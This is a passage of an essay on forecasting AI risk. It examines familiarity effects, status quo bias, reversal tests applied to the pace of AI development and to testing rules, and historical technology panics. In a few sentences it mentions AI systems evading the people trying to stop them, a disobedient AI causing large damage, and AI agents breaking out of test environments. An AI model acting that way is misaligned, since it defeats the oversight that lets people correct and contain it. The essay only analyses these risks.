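Kestin and Soares found no significant link between people's familiarity with the subject and the estimates they gave before the event. If unfamiliarity caused the worry, newcomers should have arrived more worried than people who had read about the subject for years. The newcomers then became more worried as they learned more, which also counts against unfamiliarity as the cause.

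The event cannot show that the newcomers were right to worry more. They heard a skilled advocate of one side for an hour, and an equally skilled sceptic might have made them less worried. There was no control group, and people who see the same question again after a talk may give the answer they think the speaker wants. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is a lot for one evening. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, but it compares the hypothesis that the event tended to increase worry with the hypothesis that moves in either direction were equally likely, so it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

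A calm person could also argue that the newcomers reacted to the argument because it was new to them, and that this effect had worn off in people who had heard it before. The expert group fits this idea, but only two of its ten members changed their answers. The 32 people who had heard a great deal fit it poorly, because they arrived with much the same estimates as everyone else. But people who had heard the argument years ago and stopped believing it would probably not have spent an evening at this talk.

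### When information divides people

In the 2000s, most Americans knew little about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. Those who knew more tended to like it more, and some researchers expected fear to fade as the public learned about it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009) tested this on more than 1,800 Americans in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*. They chose some participants at random to read a short, balanced account of the possible benefits and risks, and used the rest as a control group.

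People with different values gave similar answers if they had not read the text. After reading the same text, people who favoured free markets and were comfortable with hierarchy became more likely to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, while people who favoured equality and collective action became less likely to think so. The earlier link between knowing about nanotechnology and liking it probably arose because people who already liked new technology were more likely to read about nanotechnology.

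In a study of AI that reports no average change, one group could therefore have become more worried and another less. A rise in worry after reading also doesn't prove that the reader found good evidence, since the same text may have reassured another reader. Researchers who run the familiarity test need to record people's values beforehand and report the results for each group.

### Polls while AI use was growing

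Repeated polls can show whether worry fades as a country gets used to AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Meanwhile, the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. If most of the worry were fear of the new, concern should have fallen noticeably as use nearly doubled.

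However, a poll like this is weaker evidence than it looks. Pollsters question different people each time, so worry might have fallen among those who started using AI and risen among those who didn't. The technology also kept changing. Someone who had got used to a chatbot in 2023 was soon reading about AI agents, which were new to her, and hearing about new incidents, so both $U$ and $E$ in the equation were changing.

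Other surveys also find more worry than enthusiasm. In a survey reported in *Data concerns undermine AI applications for climate*, 36% of participants thought AI's risks were greater than its benefits, and 18% thought the reverse. Their concern about data privacy had grown over the past year. But the question about AI came just after questions on privacy, which probably made people think of the risks to personal data.

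### Experts' interests and a better experiment

Experts' opinions about AI are hard to interpret because experts usually work in the field. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that academic AI experts saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the general public did, and gave risk less weight in their overall view of it. This may be because they understand AI better. It may also be because people who like a technology are more likely to make it their work, and their income and reputation then depend on it.

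The same applies to people who work on AI safety, since their discipline would shrink if the danger turned out to be small. When Field asked experts how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that catastrophic risks are overstated, those in industry averaged 3.57 and safety researchers averaged 1.57. Each group's opinion matches its professional interest, so a policymaker learns more from the reasons experts give than from the opinions themselves, and more from experts whose opinions go against their interests.

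*A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) lists familiarity among the main influences on how people see AI's risks, but it also finds that researchers have not systematically studied how these perceptions form. A large employer could help fill that gap by choosing at random which staff start using AI this year and which wait until next year. Every few months, researchers would ask both groups how much they worry about a harm that using AI at work gives no evidence about, such as the $100 billion disaster. Both groups would read the same news, and the random choice would spread enthusiasts and worriers evenly between them. If worry fell further among the users, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much of the worry came from unfamiliarity.

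A forecaster cannot run that experiment on herself, but she can replace the unfamiliar cause with a familiar one. If she gives the $100 billion claim a probability of 5%, she can ask how likely she thinks the same damage is from an ordinary programming error in equally widespread software. If her answer is 1%, she should be able to say why AI is more dangerous, for example because AI, unlike a programming error, could look for ways around the people trying to stop it. If her only reason is that AI is unfamiliar, she should bring the two figures closer together. A forecaster who gives 1% for the error and 0.01% for AI has to explain the difference too.

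### Driverless cars

People can compare their fear of driverless cars with injury counts, which is not yet possible for most worries about AI. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

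That is strong evidence against the general worry that driverless cars must be more dangerous. Someone with that worry should become much less concerned about injuries when she sees the figures. If she doesn't, her worry probably has another source, such as novelty or the feeling of sitting in a car she cannot control.

The figures are less informative about deaths. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, and Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, give an estimate of 36,640 road deaths for 2025. At that rate, human drivers would have about three fatal accidents' worth of deaths in 270 million miles:

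$$270\ \text{million} \times \frac{36{,}640}{3.3\ \text{trillion}} \approx 3$$

With so few deaths to expect, luck could easily make a driverless fleet look safer or more dangerous than it is.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries had occurred. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

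California banned the cars from freeways because of a specific fault there, and it would have had the same reason to act if they had been on the road for fifty years. The cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, which a state acting on a general fear of driverless cars would probably not have allowed. The 82% figure does not address the fault, because an average over 270 million miles can hide bad behaviour in a rare situation. The fault also does not show that the cars injure more people than human drivers do. Engineers can test for it by sending the cars past closed freeway lanes many times and counting how often they go in.

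Public opinion about driverless cars seems to depend on broader attitudes. Rafe and colleagues sorted the 5,255 American adults in a Pew survey into four groups by their views on AI's risks, and the most alarmed group made up 29% of the total. The more worried groups also rated ordinary dangers in their own communities, such as speeding and drunk driving, as more serious. Speeding is a very familiar hazard, so part of the worry about AI may be a general tendency to worry, the $d$ in the equation, which would remain after people had got used to AI. When people compared AI with human drivers, their answers were more closely related to how much they trusted AI than to how worried they were.

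### Errors on the side of calm

About 100 people die on American roads every day, yet most drivers get into their cars without thinking about the danger. This is habituation, which means that people respond less to something as they encounter it repeatedly. Habituation doesn't make cars any safer, and people could get used to AI in the same way.

Using a system without accidents is some evidence that it is safe, but weaker evidence than it feels like. If each use has a probability $p$ of causing a certain harm, the chance of $k$ uses in a row without that harm is $(1-p)^k$. Someone who has used a chatbot 1,000 times without trouble has good reason to think $p$ is below about 3 in 1,000, because if it were higher, she would have had less than a 5% chance of avoiding the harm every time. But she cannot rule out a harm that happens once in 100,000 uses. About 99% of people with 1,000 uses each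 would never encounter it, yet it would happen about 10,000 times in every billion uses. Her experience is also almost no evidence about harms a chatbot cannot cause, such as an agent draining a bank account it can access.

Calm fails the familiarity test too when it comes from habit, as it does when people worry less about a harm after using something that cannot reveal it. The Dutch patients who asked chatbots about their health may be an example. They saw less risk in automated medical decisions, but those decisions are made by different systems for different purposes. Barisione and colleagues suggest that people who are good with technology may underestimate the dangers of generative AI because they are overconfident.

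Technical training does not reliably help people notice risks in AI products. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 students, most of them in computer science or data science. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as biased decisions. They also rated ten realistic uses of AI, such as a platform that ranks job applicants, without being told what might go wrong. Students who specialised in AI were more concerned about the named risks, but they recognised less risk in the realistic cases and were more willing to adopt the systems. The sample was small and came mostly from one university, but the results suggest that people can know about AI's risks and still miss them in a product they would like to use.

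Usefulness can also make a technology seem safer than it is. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* reviews research on many technologies that found people tend to see the useful ones as less risky. They are sometimes right, but saving a lawyer two hours a day doesn't make a chatbot less likely to invent a court case, so she should estimate the benefit and the risk separately.

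Optimism bias is the habit of thinking bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to other people. Carbone and colleagues found that its strength differed between groups of workers who saw digital threats differently. A simple check is to ask managers how likely an AI agent is to cause a serious loss at their own company this year, and how likely it is to do so at an average company of the same kind. If nearly every manager gives the lower figure for their own company, many must be wrong, since most companies cannot be much safer than a typical one.

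Unfamiliarity can reduce worry as well as increase it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that the British public was much less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate, which are older worries. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The University of Zurich reported that most participants worried more about present problems such as job loss than about AI threatening humanity, and that dramatic warnings of catastrophe did not reduce their concern about those problems. People may worry more about present harms because they think those harms are more probable, which would be a good reason, but some may dismiss the larger danger because it reminds them of a film.

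Sounding like science fiction is evidence against a claim only if false claims about technology sound that way more often than true ones. They probably do, since people can imagine many strange machines that nobody will ever build. But the evidence is weak, because many true claims about technology sounded just as strange before they came true. A few years ago, an AI agent breaking out of its test environment sounded like a film plot, but by 2026 engineers were counting such incidents. Someone who finds the $100 billion claim absurd should therefore say which of its five steps she thinks will not happen, and give a reason that doesn't depend on how the whole story sounds.

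## Using reversal tests to detect status quo bias

A person who is used to AI can still misjudge a proposal about it because she overvalues the way things are now. This status quo bias could make her oppose a slowdown, an acceleration or a new law. The familiarity test would not reveal it, since the present situation is what she knows best. She can look for it by asking whether the opposite change would be any better.

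### The evidence for status quo bias

In 1988 William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to imagine inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle. Some chose between four kinds of investment. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the four, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. People chose an investment much more often when the money was already in it.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original choice tasks with two groups of 311 and 316 Americans. In one task, participants divided a budget between car safety and highway safety, and were more likely to choose a given split if they had read that it was the current one. The bias also appeared, less consistently, when people chose investments and college jobs, but was largely absent when they chose the colour of a new car. Xiao and colleagues point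 out that changing a colour costs nothing and has a predictable result, whereas someone who changes jobs has to move house and may dislike the new place. Part of what looks like bias may therefore be sensible caution.

Status quo bias can be large outside the laboratory. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service. A household used to power cuts may have bought a generator, which would make cheap, unreliable service a better deal. But such differences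 seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points in both groups.

Practice seems to reduce status quo bias. *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes?* reports an experiment in which people chose health insurance several times. Groups with different starting points chose differently in the first round, but in later rounds the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Governments rarely get to repeat a decision about AI and see how each attempt turns out.

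### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed their test for a dispute about raising human intelligence, for example by genetic engineering. Even assuming the method was medically safe, critics expected bad results, because cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete harder and invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord asked whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence instead, also by a safe method. Most of the critics would presumably say no. They would then have to believe that human intelligence happens to be at a level where either raising or lowering it a little would make things worse.

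The general test applies to any quantity that can go up or down, which Bostrom and Ord call a parameter. If people think that changing it in one direction would have bad consequences overall, and that changing it in the opposite direction would too, they have to explain why no change could improve matters. If they can't, that is a reason to suspect status quo bias.

The argument behind the test concerns local optima. Let $G(x)$ be how good the consequences are when the parameter has the value $x$. That value is a local optimum if every small change makes things worse. For a small change $h$,

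$$G(x+h) \approx G(x) + h\,G'(x)$$

where $G'(x)$ is the slope of the curve at $x$. If the slope is positive, a small increase helps, and if it is negative, a small decrease helps. On a smooth curve, both can hurt only at the top of a hill, where the slope is zero. Most curves have few hilltops, so it would be a coincidence for the present value to be on one, unless something put it there.

People sometimes have good reason to oppose change in either direction. A family that keeps its living room at 20 degrees may dislike both 18 and 22, and that isn't bias, because they found the temperature they like by trying others. The reversal test only shifts the burden of proof to those who prefer the status quo, and the family can easily meet it.

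Other people pass the reversal test because they want a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever child they get. He seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have today, so he is not claiming that today's amount is ideal. The US President's Council on Bioethics had more trouble with the test. It expressed doubts about much longer lives and wondered whether lifespans had already grown too long. It then said that it would not want them shorter, and that the present average was not ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council stopped there, when it should have given its readers an argument.

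They consider four ways in which a critic of enhancement might explain why the present level should stay.

| Reply | A case where it works | Why Bostrom and Ord reject it for intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary adaptation: natural selection has already found the best value | The size of the heart relative to the body | Modern life needs more abstract reasoning than life on the savanna did, and evolution favours having descendants over living well |
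| Transition costs: changing would cost more than it gained | The United States may be right not to switch to metric units | People would pay the costs once, but the benefits would last |
| Risk: the possible losses outweigh the possible gains | Any change whose expected losses are larger than its expected gains | Unforeseen gains could be enormous, and cleverer people might prevent disasters such as pandemics |
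| Person-affecting ethics: only benefits to people who will exist anyway count | A change so radical that it replaced one person with another | People already alive would gain from being somewhat cleverer |

Bostrom and Ord add in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Suppose the best speed limit for a road is 50 miles an hour and the current limit is 60. Someone would be right to oppose both raising it to 100 and lowering it to 10, even though 60 is not the best limit.

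### The double reversal test

In Bostrom and Ord's longer test, a poison that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the damage. Almost everyone would agree that people should take the therapy.

Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. The therapy is permanent, so people will gradually become cleverer than they were before the disaster. To keep intelligence where it is, they would have to put poison back into the water or have brain surgery, which would be absurd. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this story, it should also be good to raise it by the same amount in a world where the water was never poisoned, since people end up in the same condition.

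The double reversal test is for someone who thinks that raising and lowering a parameter would both be bad overall. She imagines that a natural factor is about to move the parameter in one direction, and considers whether it would be good to intervene to keep the parameter where it is. If so, she imagines that the natural factor is later about to vanish, and considers whether it would be good to reverse the intervention. If not, there is a strong but not conclusive case that the intervention would be good even if the natural factor had never existed.

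The story works because "the status quo" can mean two things. When the poison arrives, keeping the status quo means keeping intelligence at its present level, so people have to act. When the poison disappears, it can mean doing nothing, which lets intelligence rise. Someone who simply favours the status quo then has a reason to choose either outcome, so she has to decide what she thinks of higher intelligence. Bostrom and Ord argue that her answer will already take account of transition costs, risk and the other replies, because she is judging the whole outcome.

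The test does not always favour change. Suppose everyone could be four inches taller. Doors, clothes and cars would no longer fit, and nobody would gain much. If something threatened to make people shorter, taking growth hormone might be a good idea. But people would have good reason to stop taking it if the threat passed.

### Applying the simple test to the pace of AI

To use the simple test on AI, a policymaker has to choose a parameter. The pace of development is a natural one, and she could measure it by how much the best available systems improve in a year on a fixed set of tasks. She should ask about a small change, such as 10% slower or 10% faster, because the test is weakest for proposals to stop altogether or to go ten times as fast.

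Someone who thinks that speeding up AI development by 10% would be bad and slowing it by 10% would be good passes the reversal test, as does someone who thinks the opposite, because neither claims that today's pace is best. Either may still be wrong, and the person who wants to slow down may be moved entirely by fear of the new, which this test cannot detect.

Someone who opposes both speeding up and slowing down AI development needs to explain why the current pace is right. She might say that competition has already found the right pace, much as others argue that evolution has already found the best level of a human trait. But companies compete for customers and investment, and a pace that wins those may be too fast or too slow for everyone else. Evolution is a flawed guide to living well for a similar reason, since it favors traits that help us reproduce, whether or not they make our lives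 better. In the living-room example, by contrast, the people who chose the temperature had to sit in the room themselves.

Transition costs are a better reply. A slowdown could ruin companies that have borrowed to build data centres, and an acceleration could leave schools and courts with little time to adapt. But these costs might be small for a 10% change. Bostrom and Ord answer that transition costs occur only once, while the benefits last. That answer may be weaker here than it was for human intelligence, because the pace of AI might matter a great deal for ten years and very little afterwards.

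She could also say that she has no idea which direction would be better. That is a respectable reason to leave the pace alone if the change itself would have any downside. But then she should stop saying that both changes would be harmful, and fairly modest evidence should be enough to change her mind.

Person-affecting ethics helps her least. On this view, she should consider the people who will exist whatever she decides, such as patients who need a new drug soon and workers who may lose their jobs. They may be better off with a faster or a slower pace, but there is no obvious reason why exactly the present pace should be best for them.

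She can run the same check on a forecast. Suppose she gives a 3% chance that a disobedient AI system will cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2030, and thinks the chance would be 4% if development were either faster or slower. A faster pace could leave less time for testing, and a slower one could let careless companies overtake careful ones if only the careful ones slowed down. The second explanation is reasonable, but it means her worry about a slowdown is about which companies slow down. She should then ask whether the risk would still rise if all of them did.

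### A chip shortage that ends

A double reversal for AI needs an outside event that changes the pace of development. Suppose an earthquake cuts the supply of advanced chips in half. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the pace equals the supply of chips multiplied by what researchers can achieve with each one, with both set at 1 today.

| Stage | Supply of chips | Progress per chip | Pace |
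|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The shortage begins | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Researchers find better algorithms | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| The shortage ends | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who opposes both a faster and a slower pace must then say whether it would be good for researchers to make up for the lost chips. If she says no, she prefers the slower pace and could have said so at the start. If she says yes, she has to decide what should happen when the chips come back and the pace is about to double. A government could prevent the doubling by limiting how much computing power companies use to train new systems.

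If she would happily let the pace double, she has no obvious reason to oppose a doubling today, so her opposition was probably status quo bias. But she can also favour the limit, and that answer isn't absurd in the way that poisoning the water was.

The more important difference is that intelligence helps people with almost anything they want to do, while the best pace for AI depends on how fast other things move. A driver who presses the accelerator to hold 40 miles an hour up a hill will ease off at the top. If there is a sharp bend ahead, she has a good reason to do so that has nothing to do with attachment to her current speed. Another difference is that the limit would leave chips idle, whereas the poison would damage brains. That can't fully explain why the cases differ, because it would still be foolish to lower everyone's intelligence with a harmless pill.

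Someone who opposes both speeding up and slowing down AI development needs to explain why today's pace is about right. Suppose a new generation of AI systems appears every twelve months, and outside experts need nine months to test each one. If the pace doubled, a new generation would arrive every six months and the testers would fall behind, which is a good reason not to double it. There is also a reason not to slow down much, since the testers already finish in time and people would have to wait longer for useful systems. But if testing takes fifteen months, the same reasoning favours a slower pace than today's. The argument now depends on how long testing takes, which can be measured, and not on the pace people are used to.

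### Testing opposition to regulation

People who oppose new rules for AI can take the same tests. Suppose a country's law requires two months of outside testing before a company may release a powerful system, and an industry lobbyist opposes raising this to three. If he wants it cut to one month, he passes the test. If he opposes that too, he has to explain why two months is right. He might say that lawmakers chose two months after studying how long the tests take. That is a good answer if the systems have not changed much since, but a poor one if the law was written for simple chatbots and now covers agents that can move money.

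The reversal test does not work if the country requires no testing, because there is no opposite change to ask the lobbyist about. The argument about local optima also fails at the end of a scale. Zero is the best value whenever a little testing would do more harm than good, so the current value can be the best one without any coincidence. A policymaker could instead apply the reversal test to a different parameter, such as the share of the damage a company must pay for when its system causes harm, which could go up or down in most countries.

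For the double reversal, suppose companies test their systems for two months only because their insurers require it. The insurers then drop the requirement, and the government passes a law to keep testing at two months. A few years later, the insurers again require two months of testing, on top of what the law requires. Testing will rise to four months unless the government repeals the law.

A lobbyist who supported the law and would now keep it has accepted four months of testing, so he should explain why he opposed more testing before. If he wants to repeal it, he is consistent, like the person who wanted to limit computing power after the chip shortage. He should then be able to say how many faults the third and fourth months of testing would probably find, and why finding them is not worth the delay.

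### Objections to the tests

Steve Clarke argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that Bostrom and Ord's wording needs to change, and that they missed a way of meeting the burden of proof. An attempt to improve something can backfire. For example, a minister may think that slightly slower AI development would be better but still oppose a law to slow it down because companies might move to a country with weaker rules. She may also oppose subsidies to speed it up because the money would go to companies with good lobbyists. She can oppose both without claiming that today's pace is ideal.

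It is therefore better to ask whether trying to slow development would do good and whether trying to speed it up would. It would be much less of a coincidence if both attempts did harm than if both a slower and a faster pace did. But the minister's reply now depends on a claim about how often such policies fail, which she can check against the record of similar ones. She should also apply that claim to policies she likes. If she thinks attempts to regulate usually backfire but attempts to subsidise usually work, she needs evidence for the difference.

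The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that the reversal test attacks a straw man because it treats humans as sets of parameters to be optimised. Someone who opposes making humans cleverer may object to treating them that way, without having any view about the best amount of intelligence. Many views about AI are also not about a single amount. A person might want faster work on medical uses and slower work on autonomous agents, or care mainly about who controls the systems. Asking her whether she wants more or less AI would tell a policymaker little. It is better to ask about each issue separately, and to drop the test where there is no quantity to raise or lower. Someone may think it wrong in principle to let a machine decide a prison sentence, for example, and Bostrom and Ord say their tests cannot fully deal with moral objections of that kind.

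Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, also criticizes the idea of a single scale. He argues that a rise and a fall can be bad for different reasons, since enhancing people might threaten equality while damaging them would be unjust. This is true, and it applies to AI as well, where going faster might mean less testing and going slower might mean later cures. But opposing reasons have to balance at some pace, and a person who defends today's pace still has to explain why they balance there.

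Birch's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the tests treat the present as fixed when it is constantly changing. With AI, this makes it unclear what the status quo is. It could be the current pace of development, which keeps making systems more capable, or the systems' current capabilities, which would stay the same only if development stopped. So status quo bias could lead one person to oppose any slowdown and another to demand a complete halt, and both would say they just wanted things to stay the same. Anyone who uses the test should write down which of the two they are holding fixed, then repeat the test with the other.

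In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) argues that it is sometimes rational to prefer things as they are. He uses "status quo bias" more broadly than Bostrom and Ord, to mean any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not that is a mistake. One of his examples is New Coke, which Coca-Cola introduced in 1985. It did much better than the old drink in blind taste tests, but Americans were angry that the company had withdrawn the original. Nebel defends the view that people can have reason to keep something valuable that already exists, even if they could replace it with something better.

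If someone offered to replace a village's 300-year-old oak with a slightly finer one, the villagers could reasonably refuse. If the finer tree had been there first, they could reasonably have refused the opposite swap, so their preference depends on which tree they already have. People may feel the same about a craft, a language or a way of teaching children that AI could replace with something more efficient.

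This is a good answer to the reversal test, but it applies only to things that people value for their own sake, and hardly anyone values the present pace of AI development that way. It is also a reason to want something to survive, which has no bearing on how likely a harm is. For example, loving the oak doesn't help a villager judge whether it will fall on the school.

### Bias in favour of the new

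Some people make the opposite mistake and overrate a thing because it is new. In *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, Hofmann (2019) argues that status quo bias may explain less of the opposition to new technology than critics of that opposition claim, and that progress bias, which favors new technology, may be just as strong. He proposes a test for reducing progress bias. In a review, *Biases in bioethics*, Hofmann (2023) includes AI among the technologies whose future benefits people in ethical debates take for granted.

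Some experimental evidence supports such a pull. Reis, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The innovation bias*, tracked people's hand movements while they chose between pairs of options. When one option was a present-day thing, such as a car, their hands drifted towards the alternative, whether it was more innovative, such as a self-driving car, or historical, such as a carriage. These movements are small, and may have little to do with what the same people would think after deliberating for a month on a government committee.

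In *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (2014), Caviola, Mannino and colleagues list more biases that would turn people against enhancement than in favour of it, and suggest that public opinion is therefore too negative. But the number of biases on each side is a poor guide to their combined effect, because one strong bias can outweigh six weak ones. It is better to test the particular judgment for bias.

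We can test for both biases at once by imagining that the old and new things had arrived in the opposite order. Suppose a hospital manager is deciding whether to let an AI system read X-rays instead of radiologists. After deciding, she imagines a hospital where AI has read the X-rays for thirty years and someone proposes to replace it with radiologists. The accuracy, cost and quality of the evidence are the same in both cases.

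| | She chooses AI when AI is new | She chooses radiologists when AI is new |
|---|---|---|
| **She chooses AI when radiologists are new** | No sign of either bias | Status quo bias |
| **She chooses radiologists when radiologists are new** | Progress bias | No sign of either bias |

She has to keep the evidence the same because thirty years of use normally reveals faults that a short trial misses. If she prefers the older method for that reason, she is responding to evidence. She should also leave out the cost of switching, or she may mistake a sensible wish to avoid retraining everyone for bias.

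### Harm that cannot be undone

Irreversible harm can give someone a good reason to oppose a faster pace. Suppose a company can release a powerful system now, or wait a year and find out for certain whether it is dangerous. If it proves dangerous, the company will not release it. Let $p$ be the probability that it is dangerous, $B$ the benefit if it is safe, $L$ the loss if the company releases a dangerous system, and $c$ the cost of waiting. The two choices are worth

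$$V_{\text{now}} = (1-p)B - pL \qquad\qquad V_{\text{wait}} = (1-p)B - c$$

so waiting is better if $pL$ is greater than $c$. With a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss, it is worth paying up to $1 billion to wait. If the company could repair all the damage for $5 billion, it would be worth paying only up to $50 million. A person who becomes much more cautious when harm is permanent may simply be doing this sum correctly.

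However, the sum favours a slower pace and doesn't show that today's pace is right. Someone who opposes an acceleration because mistakes would be permanent should explain why she doesn't support a slowdown for the same reason. She may have an answer, because delay can also do permanent harm. For example, a patient may die a year before AI helps to find a cure, and deaths like hers belong in $c$. In his 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom weighs both kinds of loss.

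A danger may also have a threshold, so that a small increase in pace leads to disaster. If today's pace is just below the threshold, it could be the best one even though nobody chose it. But people rarely know where the threshold is. If it could be anywhere over a wide range, a small change of pace in either direction only slightly changes the chance of crossing it. The expected result then changes smoothly with pace, so the argument about local optima applies again.

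The double reversal test has a different problem with irreversible steps. It assumes that people can still undo their response after the outside event has passed. Nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm, and a limit on computing power would work only for as long as governments could enforce it. Someone who likes today's pace might therefore prefer to leave the chip shortage alone because she does not trust anyone to slow development down later. Her refusal is a judgment about governments and should not be mistaken for bias or a preference for slower AI.

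### Do these exercises change judgments?

The closest thing to an experimental reversal test comes from philosophy. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and expected most of them to refuse to plug in. Many philosophers concluded that people care about reality, not only about how their lives feel. Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking people to imagine they were already in such a machine and to say whether they would leave. If people cared that much about reality, nearly all should have chosen to leave, but in some versions about half chose to stay. Dan Weijers tried to remove the status quo by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent time both in the machine and outside it. Opinion was much more evenly divided than when people considered plugging in themselves.

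These studies suggest that preference for the status quo explains some of the usual refusal. They are weaker evidence that a reversal test changes anyone's mind, because they compared different versions of the question and did not ask people to reconsider an opinion. The versions also differed in other ways. For example, people may advise a stranger to choose something they would not choose for themselves.

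Caviola and colleagues suggested, but did not run, a more direct study of whether people judge cognitive enhancement differently after applying the reversal test to it.

There is more evidence about other ways of reducing bias. In *Breaking the Status-Quo*, Bastian, Fredriks and Englis (2026) gave 283 Americans, just under half of whom had ever started a business, three business decisions, each with one option that kept things as they were. Beforehand, some participants learned about status quo bias and then wrote about times when they had repeated an old choice without considering others. Some did these in the opposite order, and the rest described sketches of everyday scenes. Those who described sketches chose the status quo an average of 0.90 times out of three, compared with 0.56 for those who learned about the bias first and 0.70 for those who wrote first.

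The fall from 0.90 to 0.56 is large for a task that took only a few minutes. The fall to 0.70 is less certain because it was barely significant, even though Bastian and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. They also don't know how long the effect lasts. Choosing the status quo less often is an improvement only if people had been choosing it too often. Someone who has just read that people cling to the status quo may reject it even when it is the best option.

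The Behavioural Insights Team tested whether advice from an AI system would help people make decisions, in a trial with 3,793 British and American adults (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). The trial covered a close relative of status quo bias, the habit of sticking with something because one has already paid for it, but not status quo bias itself. Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard of a better room that was free. Without advice, people who had already paid a large fee were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel than those who had paid a small deposit. The gap was 16 points among people who saw AI advice by default.

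The benefit disappeared when participants later faced a similar choice without the AI system. Those who had used it did no better than the others. In a different task, the advice made people more susceptible to a trick that shops use to sell an expensive option. The groups also became harder to compare, because 94% of the people without AI finished the survey, compared with only 70% of those who saw the advice by default. The trial gives some support for applying a reversal test at the moment of decision, but little for expecting the same effect from a course on bias taken months earlier.

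None of these experiments used a reversal test on people's judgments about AI, so they cannot show how much difference it would make. To find out, researchers could describe an imaginary country to two groups, telling one that the country's companies release a new generation of AI every six months and the other that they do so every twelve. Both groups would read the same facts about the benefits and dangers, then say which pace would be best. If each group tended to prefer the current pace it had read about, that would show status quo bias. The researchers could give half of each group the reversal test before they answered. If the test works, the two groups' answers should differ less among people who took it than among those who did not, whether answers overall move towards a faster pace or a slower one.

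## Building a fair list of past technology fears

Tests for bias can show that a person has poor reasons for her worry or her calm, but they can't show how often fears about new technology come true. A forecaster has to count past cases to find that out. People who call AI just the latest thing to frighten the public are assuming they know the result of such a count, though few of them have made one.

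### The argument from past panics

David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, dismissed the fear that AI will destroy jobs as a "Luddite idea", according to Michigan Public's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026). The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. One comparison like this proves little, but the argument is stronger if fears of new technology repeatedly follow the same course.

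In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, Grady and Castro argue that fears about new technologies follow a "tech panic cycle". At first few people know about a technology, so there is little fear. Alarm then spreads among campaigners, threatened industries, journalists and politicians until it peaks. Once the public starts using the technology, it becomes clear that many of the fears will not come true. Eventually people take the technology for granted, and the alarmists move on to newer ones.

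Grady and Castro's main cases are printed books, recorded sound and film. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides and murders. In the 1920s newspapers blamed jazz for delinquency, and a German physician blamed it for tooth decay. In 1916 the British Home Secretary, Herbert Samuel, said that films were to a considerable extent responsible for a rise in juvenile delinquency, but by 1932 he was telling Parliament that there would probably be more crime if the cinema had never existed. Grady and Castro also answer people who say that this time is different. Newspapers once said that bicycles drove people insane, although the technology critic Tristan Harris has claimed that nobody got upset about them.

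Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, explains why such fears recur. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941, the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In Orben's account, the public worries about a new technology, and politicians gain attention by sharing the worry but leave scientists to find answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technology affects people, so they start over with the same questions about addiction and violence that others asked about the last technology. Before they can answer them, a newer technology arrives and the cycle restarts.

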